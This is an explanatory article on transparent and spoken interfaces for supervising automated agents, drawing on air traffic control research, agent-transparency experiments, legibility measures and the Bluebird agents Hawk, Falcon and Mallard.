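# Spoken and other transparent interfaces for supervising automated agents

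## What a supervisor needs to know about an automated agent

An automated agent is a computer system that chooses actions and carries them out, rather than only displaying information for a person to act on. The supervisor is the person who watches the agent's work, can overrule it, and usually still answers for the result. An interface is transparent to the degree that it lets the supervisor know what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Designers have mostly built such interfaces with graphics and text. With a spoken interface, the agent states its commands and intentions aloud in words the supervisor already uses, and may also take spoken commands.

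Air traffic control is a good place to study the idea, because controllers already speak their commands in fixed phrases and several research groups are building experimental agents to issue the same commands. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in operation makes a controller's decisions, and that current tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts but leave the controller to resolve them.

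### One clearance, sent two ways

Controllers work in sectors, which are blocks of airspace. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, sectors range from a few cubic miles around the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude. Controllers direct aircraft with clearances, which are instructions or permissions to change height, heading or speed. Carvell and colleagues describe trainees at the college of the British air traffic provider NATS, who must keep aircraft either at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers express most heights as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so flight level 170 is roughly 17,000 feet.

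Suppose an agent controls a sector where one aircraft, BIGJET 347, must descend from flight level 210 while another crosses beneath it at flight level 160. The agent chooses flight level 170 for BIGJET 347, which leaves exactly the required 1,000 feet between the two aircraft.

The agent can send that clearance silently, by data link. AIN's *Eurocontrol upgrades cockpit/ATC datalink* (2008) describes the system at Maastricht, an upper-airspace control centre run by the European agency Eurocontrol, where text messages between the controller's screen and the cockpit's supplement voice. What the supervisor knows of a silent clearance depends on the display and on where the supervisor is looking. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) gave controllers a scrolling list of the clearances that two experimental agents had issued.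 With such a list in view, the supervisor can read "170", compare it with the crossing traffic, and read it again a minute later. A supervisor studying another corner of the sector may learn of the descent only when the aircraft's height readout starts to fall, which would be late to discover that the agent had sent 160 by mistake.

The same clearance can go out by radio. The British Civil Aviation Authority's manual of radio phrases, *CAP 413* (2026), gives the wording: "BIGJET 347, when ready descend FL170, report leaving FL210." The crew then repeats the instruction and adds its callsign, and the controller can catch an error in this readback. The supervisor hears all of this without looking at anything. "When ready" lets the pilot choose when to descend, so a supervisor who hears it knows not to worry if the aircraft stays level for a while.

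Speech has drawbacks that the list does not. The sentence runs to about nineteen words once the speaker pronounces every digit, which takes about eleven seconds at the manual's maximum of 100 words a minute, and the readback takes nearly as long again. Only one station can usefully talk at a time, and afterwards there is nothing to reread. Data link has also been slow. FlightGlobal reported that in early trials at Maastricht an average exchange took 49 seconds, too slow for urgent tactical messages. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at Eurocontrol Maastricht UAC* presents a later prototype, ARGOS, that would send height clearances by data link and then do part of the readback's work without speech, by checking the clearances on the ground against data the aircraft transmits.

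Neither version includes the reason for 170, the presence of the aircraft at 160, or whether the agent plans to bring BIGJET 347 lower five minutes later. Spoken clearances alone are therefore of limited help to a supervisor, because they contain only the command and not the reasoning or plans behind it.

Research agents mostly work without speaking. In the NATS course, trainees talk to a simulation pilot, a person who plays the aircraft crews. When Carvell and colleagues adapted the course's examinations for agents, they let the agents act through a software interface and did not assess communication.

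### Four tasks, and why watching is hard

As the descent shows, a supervisor must notice that the agent has acted or failed to act, understand what this means for the other traffic, anticipate where it leads, and intervene if necessary while there is still time. The first three tasks serve intervention, which also takes skill of its own because the supervisor has to find a better clearance and issue it.

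People do these things badly when automation does most of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument starts with designers, who automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over needs skill, and skill decays without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also have to take over when the process is behaving oddly, which calls for more skill than usual. They need to know the current situation too. Bainbridge argued that operators carry in their heads a set of predictions and decisions already worked out from the raw readings, and that this takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come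 in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process, but a supervisor responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

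The last difficulty Bainbridge raises is that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if someone must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. This requirement applies to how the agent decides as well as to its interface. If an agent works out its clearances in a way no controller would recognise, a controller can't check its reasoning, even if it announces the clearances in perfect radio phrases.

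A person is out of the loop when they know too little about a task to notice a fault or take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the system fail. People who knew less about their situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

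Slides by SA Technologies, a human-factors consultancy, divide the problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. Before Air France flight 447 was lost in 2009, its crew did the first but not the second. *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (Bogg, 2022) recounts from the accident report that the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked a speed sensor. The crew knew the autopilot was off but not why, and they took ten seconds to identify the likely fault. Even then, they could find no logical link between what they perceived and the messages on the aircraft's displays, and they never regained a working understanding of the situation. An interface that speaks only commands would also leave a supervisor without the reason for a failure.

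### Situation awareness and workload

The Air France crew lost what researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition, the most cited, has three levels. At the first, a person perceives the relevant facts, such as that BIGJET 347 is at 210 and descending and the other aircraft is at 160. At the second, the person understands what these facts mean for the goal, here that the two aircraft will cross with only the minimum separation. At the third, the person projects that BIGJET 347 will be level at 170 before the tracks cross, provided its crew starts down soon enough. These levels match the tasks of noticing, understanding and anticipating, but do not cover intervening. Bogg stresses Endsley's remark that a person with perfect situation awareness can still make the wrong decision.

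Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks factual questions, such as what level BIGJET 347 is at, which aircraft it is closest to conflicting with and where it will be in two minutes. The score is the proportion of answers that match the simulator's record.

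SAGAT does not rely on people's opinion of their own awareness, but its blank screen tests memory. Sarter and Woods, whose rival definition Bogg also reviews, define situation awareness as all the knowledge a person can access and fit into a coherent picture when required. On that view, a controller who can find an aircraft's height at a glance has the awareness that matters, even if she can't recall the figure. Bogg's own experiments partly supported this concern. SAGAT scores were unusually low even where participants performed well and made good decisions, and he came to prefer decision quality as a measure. A SAGAT result is therefore more trustworthy when it agrees with how people controlled the traffic.

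The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also go through all fifteen pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight *w* is the number of times the participant picks it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings *r*, (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15. Many experimenters skip the pairs and take the plain average.

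A low NASA-TLX workload score can mean that the person has stopped following the agent, so evaluators need to read it alongside a measure of awareness or performance.

### How much the agent does

The choosing and doing of a task can fall to person and machine in many proportions, and researchers grade these as levels of automation. Bogg's experiments with a speaking agent used four:

| Level | Who chooses the clearance | Who sends it |
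|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The person | The person |
| Delegation of chosen tasks ("playbook") | The person picks a task from a prepared set | The agent, for that task only |
| Decision support | The agent proposes, the person decides | The agent, once the person has decided |
| Supervision | The agent | The agent, unless the person steps in |

"Supervisor" fits the last row best, but the person answers for the result in all four.

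The middle rows exist largely because of the out-of-the-loop problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved. Endsley and Kiris had already found that the level of control a person keeps is a major factor in how much awareness they lose. But involvement can add to the operator's work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance got worse with computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

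One system can span several levels of automation. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that would show controllers the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Hendrickx says that the development plan behind it, at Maastricht, is designed to bypass the stage in which machines make most decisions and operators monitor them. Maastricht would instead fully automate simple traffic first, with only the system itself and a few engineers supervising, and expand gradually from there. Controllers would keep the complex cases. This plan responds to Bainbridge's warning by removing the operator's monitoring role instead of giving the operator better information. It leaves open what happens when simple traffic becomes complex and passes to a controller who has not been following it.

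### The claim for speech

Transparency is how far an interface lets the supervisor see what the agent is doing, why, and what comes next. Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer the agent's goal from what it does or says. An explanation is a statement of why the agent chose one action over another. The spoken descent clearance is fairly legible as a command, but it includes no explanation.

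Speech is said to ease supervision because it puts the agent's commands in a form people already monitor and correct. Controllers know how a proper clearance sounds, so they may notice a wrong level or a missing callsign without studying how the agent works. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) already leans towards this idea, setting out a test in which instructors judge the agent's interpretability partly by how well its output matches standard phraseology. Bogg adds that a voice leaves the eyes free for the radar display and that people may trust an agent with a human voice more readily, but more trust helps only if the agent deserves it.

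The sources already cited give grounds for doubt. If people can write down numbers without noticing them, they can presumably also hear a long run of correct clearances without noticing them. Trained listeners also sometimes miss important errors. In an accident described by the CAA, a pilot mistook a clearance to descend to 2,400 feet for one to 400 feet and read it back in non-standard words. The controller did not catch the mistake, and everyone on board died.

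There is little direct evidence on spoken interfaces because few researchers have tested them. Bogg cites a 2020 review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experimental studies of people working with autonomous agents. People and agents communicated by text chat in 39 of the studies and by voice in two.

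## Disclosing intentions, reasons and limits

Few researchers have tested agents that speak, so most of the evidence on what an agent should disclose comes from agents that show text and graphics on screens. An agent that clears an aircraft to descend could also tell the supervisor its plan for the aircraft, its reason for choosing that level, or its doubts about whether the descent will work, but each addition gives the supervisor more to take in.

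### The three levels

Many experimenters organise these additions with a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) worked out what an agent would have to disclose to support each of Endsley's levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). They also drew on a framework that describes agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and on John Lee's proposal that operators should see a machine's purpose, process and performance.

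Here is how the model applies to the descent of BIGJET 347, with illustrative wording:

| Level | What the agent discloses | The descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Descending BIGJET 347 to flight level 170, then to flight level 110 after the crossing." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | "170 is the lowest level that keeps 1,000 feet above the aircraft crossing at 160." |
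| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "BIGJET 347 should be level two minutes before the tracks cross. Its crew may start down late, which would leave less room for the next descent." |

The standard radio clearance covers only the action in level 1. The three statements total about seventy words and would take about forty seconds to speak at the radio manual's maximum speed. A supervisor could read them in perhaps a third of that time and skip whatever she already knew.

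In Endsley's scheme, a person needs the lower levels to reach the higher ones, but Chen and colleagues treated their levels as separate kinds of information that a designer can combine. They suggested that when time is short, the proposed action and the expected outcome may be enough without the reasoning. For the descent, that might be "BIGJET 347 to 170, level before the crossing". The idea would suit speech, where every sentence takes seconds, but nobody had tested it when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the field for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

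Chen and colleagues did not expect disclosure always to raise trust, because a supervisor who sees more of an unreliable agent's workings should trust it less. They looked instead at how people respond to the agent's decisions. A supervisor can accept a correct decision or wrongly override it. If the decision is wrong, she can accept it, correct it, or catch the error but replace it with a mistake of her own. A display that only makes people more likely to agree with the agent will help when the agent is right and do harm when it is wrong, so researchers have to report results for both cases.

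They expected workload to rise, since the operator has more to read. An agent could offset part of the increase by doing calculations that the operator would otherwise do, such as estimating each plan's chance of success.

The three levels originally described only the agent's own decisions. Bhaskara also describes a 2013 model by Lyons that includes which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine, and where the machine gets its information. In Lyons's example, a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over if someone has compromised the sensors.

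The army researchers later added the division of labour to their own model. Their revision, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), also treats disclosure as changing during a task. A new plan changes the reasons and the expected outcomes, and when an expectation fails, the agent returns to planning. If BIGJET 347 stays at 210 for four minutes, the agent's statement that it will be level before the crossing is no longer true. The agent can overwrite that statement on a screen, but if it gave the statement aloud, it needs to speak again and the supervisor needs to notice the correction.

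### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that most clearly supports the model. College students commanded a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. For each mission an agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as its second choice, and the student picked one. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report.

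The simplest display showed only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, with a text box and a wheel-shaped chart that showed how factors such as speed and coverage had influenced the recommendation. The most detailed display also showed the agent's uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right choices overall |
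|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara, with the plan-only figures worked back from the gains in the review. The last column combines the rates, assuming five right recommendations for every three wrong ones. A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, and students who saw only the plan did little better. Seeing the reasons helped students accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Adding the uncertainty information raised the rejection rate for wrong recommendations by 14 percentage points, but the acceptance rate for right ones by only 2. Students with the fullest display still accepted about one wrong recommendation in five.

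Neither response time nor workload increased. Students trusted the agent's decisions more with the most detailed display than with the least detailed one. But the agent's supporting information was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent gives false reasons.

The army researchers' 2018 paper offers one explanation of why reasons help. An agent may say that it planned around three constraints when the operator knows that one of them no longer matters. In the descent, the supervisor may have just agreed by telephone that the aircraft at 160 will go lower. If the agent has said that it chose 170 because of that aircraft, she can see at once that BIGJET 347 could also go lower. If the agent had given only the clearance, she would have to work out the connection herself.

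Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different screen layout and separated projected outcomes from uncertainty. Students again performed best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but they took significantly longer to decide. They probably spent the extra time reading, because the new layout moved the agent's information off the map into a panel of text and sliding bars below it. Students also rated the fullest display the least usable, although Bhaskara notes that the published account gives too little detail to judge whether this was more than chance.

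A longer test, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), had 131 undergraduates complete 200 missions each, with at most 25 seconds for each decision. The agent's advice was right 75% of the time. The sparse display showed how heavily the agent weighted each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The full display added the environmental factors the agent had considered and their projected effects on both plans. With the full display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported lower workload. With the sparse display, they had to work out for themselves how conditions such as rain would change a vehicle's figures. The full display did this for them, reducing their work as Chen and colleagues had predicted.

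About half the students also saw whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. These labels made no overall difference. When the agent was only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, but were no better at telling the two apart. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a similar experiment in which the system told participants to slow down and check the display whenever their trust seemed inappropriate. These warnings did not improve accuracy either, but greater transparency again did.

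These results may explain why uncertainty information helped in Mercado's experiment when confidence labels did not. Mercado's agent named the source of its uncertainty, such as the effect of fog, so the student could take the fog into account. A confidence label gives the person nothing specific to check. For an air traffic agent, "the crew may start descending late" would probably be more useful than "80% confident", because the supervisor can then watch for the start of the descent.

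### When an extra detail hurts

Wright and colleagues tested an agent called RoboLeader, which suggested route changes to people guiding a convoy through a simulated town. The participants also had to watch for threats and answer messages. In one version, RoboLeader only announced that it recommended a change. In another, it added the reason, such as dense fog. In the fullest version, it also said how old its information was, such as one hour.

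Participants who received the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who received only the announcement. Adding the age of the report eliminated this gain, even though the participants who saw it reported the most trust in the agent. A high trust rating is therefore poor evidence that a display works. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted, and RoboLeader did not explain what the report's age implied. An agent that includes such a detail should also explain its implications, for example that the fog may have cleared and the original route may be usable.

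Participants in that experiment knew little about the alternative route. When Wright and colleagues ran another experiment in which participants had information about both routes, the benefit of reasons disappeared. According to the 2018 paper on situation awareness-based agent transparency, reasons harmed people who had rated themselves prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. An experienced controller with the whole sector on her screen is more like the better-informed participants, so reasons may help her less than they help a student who knows only what the agent discloses.

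Wright and colleagues found another mixed result when people planned routes for a simulated team of soldiers and a robot. Participants used the least fuel when the display showed the agent's reasons along with the routes. They used somewhat more when it also predicted the effect of each choice, and the most when it showed only routes. They spent longer at each checkpoint with either display that included reasons than with routes alone.

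Predictions were more useful in experiments with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Selkowitz and colleagues used SAGAT-style questions to test what participants knew about the robot. Participants who saw its plans, reasons and predictions understood its reasons and anticipated its actions better than those who saw only plans and reasons. Participants knew its current state equally well with every display, and adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit. The improvements were modest, as the choice of display accounted for roughly 6 or 7% of the variation in scores. In an earlier study of the robot, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues had found no improvement in situation awareness.

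Disclosure can also add work. Helldin and colleagues gave people information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors behind an automated target classifier. With this information, people classified more targets correctly, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

### What the reviews find

Bhaskara's 2017 review drew on five studies, largely from the research programme that produced the army model. Disclosing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but disclosing further information did not reliably do so. Only one study measured situation awareness, and none checked whether participants understood more accurately how the agent worked. The theory is that disclosure helps by improving that understanding, so the studies showed some benefit but did not show that the theory explains it.

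Later reviews drew on more experiments. The 2024 paper on automation use cites a 2020 review by Bhaskara and colleagues, along with two others, for the finding that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking more time or effort. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments. The review found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, with no added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its actions. That conclusion does not extend to people who only monitor, the group Bainbridge worried about most.

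Results in that review also varied with how well designers had integrated the agent's information into the main display. This could be a problem for speech, because it comes from outside the display and the supervisor has to match what she hears to the right aircraft on screen.

Most participants in the drone experiments were students, but van de Merwe has also tested working mariners. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload.

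A more sceptical review, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled the measured effects from ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That average may hide displays that work well, because experimenters in this field have added different information to different screens for different tasks. Still, a designer can't assume that a new display will help just because it discloses more.

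*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier experiments in which fuller displays made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the advice. Most of the benefit came from their accepting more right advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with the fuller display caught fewer of the agent's errors and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

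This matters more when the agent is usually right. In a made-up example, an agent proposes 1,000 clearances, of which 50 are wrong. With a sparse display, the supervisor accepts 80% of the right ones and catches 60% of the wrong ones, so she makes 790 correct decisions and lets 20 errors through. With a fuller display, she accepts 96% of the right ones but catches only 40% of the wrong ones, so she makes 932 correct decisions and lets 30 errors through. The fuller display would be worse for air traffic control, even though it leads to more correct decisions, because a single missed error can put two aircraft too close together.

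The drone experiments may also make supervision look easier than it is. The agents were wrong in at least a quarter of the missions, and the software prompted participants for a decision every time. A supervisor of a reliable agent might go days without encountering an error, and nothing would prompt her to choose between a Plan A and a Plan B. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants who knew in advance that the automation was highly reliable tended to accept its wrong advice, and greater transparency did not fix this. The researchers suspected that participants had not looked closely enough at the information they were given.

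Almost all of this evidence concerns visual displays, but Chen's laboratory has also considered sound. In its press release *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), the laboratory includes hearing among the channels a transparent interface could use and warns against overwhelming the person with information.

### How soon the goal becomes clear

The transparency experiments mostly measured what people knew or decided, but a supervisor also needs to know early enough to intervene. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a formal measure of this for robots. If a robot arm takes the most direct path to one of two objects that are close together, a person watching may not know which one it is reaching for until it has nearly arrived. If the arm swings out to one side at the start, she can tell much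 sooner.

Their legibility score is the probability that the observer gives to the agent's true goal, averaged over the movement, with early moments counting for more:

*L* = ∫ *P*(*G* | *ξ*₀→ₜ) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Both integrals run from the start of the movement, at time 0, to its end at time *T*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *L* is the legibility score, between 0 and 1.
- *G* is the agent's true goal.
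- *t* is the time since the movement began.
- *ξ*₀→ₜ is the part of the movement that the observer has seen by time *t*.
- *P*(*G* | *ξ*₀→ₜ) is the probability she gives to the true goal after seeing that part.
- *f*(*t*) is the weight of time *t*. Dragan and colleagues suggest *T* − *t*, which falls steadily to zero.

If the observer reports her view only at *n* separate moments, the score becomes (*f*₁*p*₁ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability she gives to the true goal at the *i*th moment and *f*ᵢ is that moment's weight.

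Suppose an agent plans to steer BIGJET 347 behind a crossing aircraft, but the supervisor thinks it might equally well be planning to pass in front. She judges the agent's plan at three moments, with weights 3, 2 and 1. The weights and probabilities are illustrative. If the agent starts with a gentle turn that fits either plan, she might give the true plan probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for a score of (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.60. If the agent starts with a sharper turn, the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, for a score of 0.86.

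The sharper turn takes the aircraft further from its direct route. It is also less predictable, as Dragan and colleagues define the term. A movement is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the movement, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. They score predictability as *e*^(−*C*), where *C* is the quantity that the observer expects the agent to keep low, such as distance flown. A supervisor who knew that BIGJET 347 was going to pass behind would expect an efficient turn, and the sharp one might puzzle her.

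An announcement can make the goal clear without the detour. Suppose the agent says that it will pass behind, and the supervisor believes that such announcements are right 95 times in 100. Her probability for the true plan starts at 0.95 and rises to about 0.97 and then 0.99 as she watches the gentle turn. The score is 0.96, higher than for the sharp turn, and the aircraft doesn't fly the extra miles. Knowing the plan also lets her notice if the aircraft deviates from it.

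A false announcement does more harm than silence. If the agent says it will pass in front and then goes behind, the same supervisor initially gives the true plan a probability of only 0.05. Even at the last moment, when the movement strongly suggests passing behind, she gives that plan only about 0.32. The score drops to 0.10, compared with 0.60 for the same gentle turn with no announcement. A supervisor who believed the agent more would take longer to accept the evidence of its movement.

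Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the agent's true goal, which is easier in a simulation than in operation. The scores also depend on the supervisor paying attention, and they don't measure whether she had time to act on what she learned or whether the goal was a good one. For example, an agent that announced a descent to flight level 160, into the crossing traffic, and then carried it out would score close to 1. In the army model, legibility covers the agent's intentions at level 1, and a supervisor would still need the reasons and expected outcomes to judge whether those intentions were sound.

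## Making an air traffic agent readable to controllers

Professional controllers can compare an agent's clearances with what they would have done, which the students in the drone experiments could not do. Two European research programmes have used this expertise to work out what an air traffic agent should disclose. One is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The other is at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which is developing a digital controller called DIRC.

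Both programmes aim to handle more traffic without a matching rise in staff. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) explains that one tactical controller normally directs each British sector, so adding controllers could require a major redesign of the airspace. An agent avoids that problem only if supervising it takes a controller less effort than doing the same work.

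### How Hawk and Falcon choose a clearance

Bluebird has two prototype agents that choose clearances in very different ways. One of them, Hawk, follows rules. According to Carvell and colleagues, Hawk's developers interviewed experts, discussed training exercises with instructors and studied training materials, then built a decision tree from what they learned. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Hawk's main rules keep aircraft apart, and its other rules shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance.

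Falcon searches for a complete plan that keeps aircraft safely apart and brings each one to its required exit point and level as efficiently as possible. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints with a flight level at each, and adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. CMA-ES generates many variations on a plan, scores them, and concentrates the next batch around the best ones.

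Hawk and Falcon might both clear BIGJET 347 to flight level 170. Hawk would choose that level to follow a rule, such as keeping 1,000 feet above the aircraft crossing at 160. Falcon would choose it because plans containing that level had scored better than the alternatives. A controller would recognise Hawk's rule as a reason, while Falcon's score combines the effects of every waypoint and level in the plan.

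The agents work in BluebirdDT, a simulation of British airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a link from the simulation to live or recorded traffic, which would let researchers assess agents on real traffic. The Hawk and Falcon trials by Carvell and colleagues and by Procter and colleagues used simulated exercises, so they don't show how either agent would handle live traffic.

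### What controllers made of them

After talking to controllers, Procter and colleagues chose two kinds of information to display. The first was the relevant aircraft, the traffic that limits what a selected aircraft can do safely and efficiently. For example, if a controller selected BIGJET 347, the display would circle the aircraft crossing at 160. The second was the agent's plan, drawn as magenta lines across the sector.

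Only Falcon had plans to display, so controllers watching Hawk had to infer from its list of past clearances whether it was acting consistently. In the army model's terms, the relevant aircraft show part of the agent's reasoning and the plans show its intentions, but neither shows its uncertainty.

The agents also identify relevant aircraft differently. Hawk marks any aircraft that might lose the required separation from the selected one. Falcon starts with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and finds the traffic in its way. It then finds the traffic that affects those aircraft, and optimises the plans for the whole group together. Falcon might circle an aircraft far from BIGJET 347 because it limits where the crossing aircraft can go. The circle would be correct, but a controller would have to work out how the circled aircraft is connected to BIGJET 347.

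The controllers commented aloud while watching both agents run a simulated sector. At one point Hawk treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because faster traffic was catching up with it. The controllers disagreed, saying "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about slow overtaking. Without the circles, they might have noticed an unnecessary clearance but not which aircraft had prompted it.

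Controllers generally found Hawk easy to interpret, but one case baffled them. Hawk kept directing an aircraft called AKK8 by compass headings when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," they said. The circles could show the traffic around AKK8, but not the rule that was keeping it on a heading.

Falcon's complete plans had clear benefits, but the controllers found its behaviour harder to interpret. One comment was that Falcon showed what it intended to do with all the other flights as well as the relevant traffic, and "it is a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Falcon's complexity. But Falcon's display also contained more than Hawk's, so the sessions don't show how much of the difficulty came from the complicated algorithm and how much from the crowded screen. Researchers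 could separate the two effects by hiding Falcon's plans or showing only the plan for the selected aircraft.

Procter and colleagues concluded that controllers may distrust an agent that does not control traffic to their standards, even if its behaviour is transparent and safe. Controllers could become "a lot more negative" when an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, and more so if it happened again.

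Those standards go beyond the minimum distances. Carvell and colleagues explain that NATS teaches trainees to issue clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. Suppose an agent lets BIGJET 347 keep descending towards the level of the crossing aircraft, planning to stop the descent in two minutes. If it does, the aircraft never come too close, but a controller would still object because a radio failure during those two minutes could leave BIGJET 347 descending into the other aircraft's path. Displaying the agent's plan would make this weakness easier to see, and controllers would be right to trust the agent less.

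These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues report comments without saying how many controllers took part, and they did not measure workload, situation awareness or the proportion of errors that controllers caught. The method also made people pay attention by having them talk continuously about what the agent was doing, so a supervisor on a quiet shift might miss the mistakes they noticed.

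### Agent Mallard

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, another agent that Bluebird researchers are developing, which is meant to combine rules that controllers recognise with planning further ahead. Mallard works only in systemised airspace, where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes with parallel lanes on either side. The two lanes are 7 nautical miles apart, and aircraft stay within 1 nautical mile of their assigned line, so aircraft in different lanes are at least 5 nautical miles apart. With fixed lanes, Mallard has only a few options, whereas a controller who steers an aircraft in steps of 5 degrees has 72 headings to choose from.

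Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft, ignoring the others.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic under different conditions, including changes in wind, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact.
3. If two aircraft would come too close, it classifies the conflict by their vertical movements, relative headings and relative speeds. Each class has a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both aircraft into side lanes or sending one lower.
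4. It tries the highest-ranked remedy and simulates the whole sector again. If this creates another conflict, it looks for a remedy to that one too, up to a limit of three remedies in a row. When it reaches a dead end, it undoes the last remedy and tries the next on the list.
5. It adopts the first complete safe plan it finds. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

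With six remedies for each conflict, there would be at most 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences of three. A computer can check these quickly, and a controller can follow any one of them because each step is a familiar manoeuvre. Mallard also records which conflict led to which remedy and which clearance, so an explanation drawn from this record describes the steps Mallard actually took to reach its decision.

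Mallard stores each part of a plan as a planned action with three elements:

*P* = ⟨*C*ₜᵣᵢ𝑔𝑔ₑᵣ, *A*, *C*꜀ₒₘₚₗₑₜᵢₒₙ⟩

*P* is the planned action, *A* is the clearance, and the two *C* terms are the trigger, which must hold before Mallard issues the clearance, and the completion condition, which shows the aircraft has complied. For BIGJET 347's next descent, the trigger might be that the crossing aircraft has passed and is more than 5 nautical miles away. The clearance would be "descend to flight level 110", and the completion condition would be that BIGJET 347 is level at 110.

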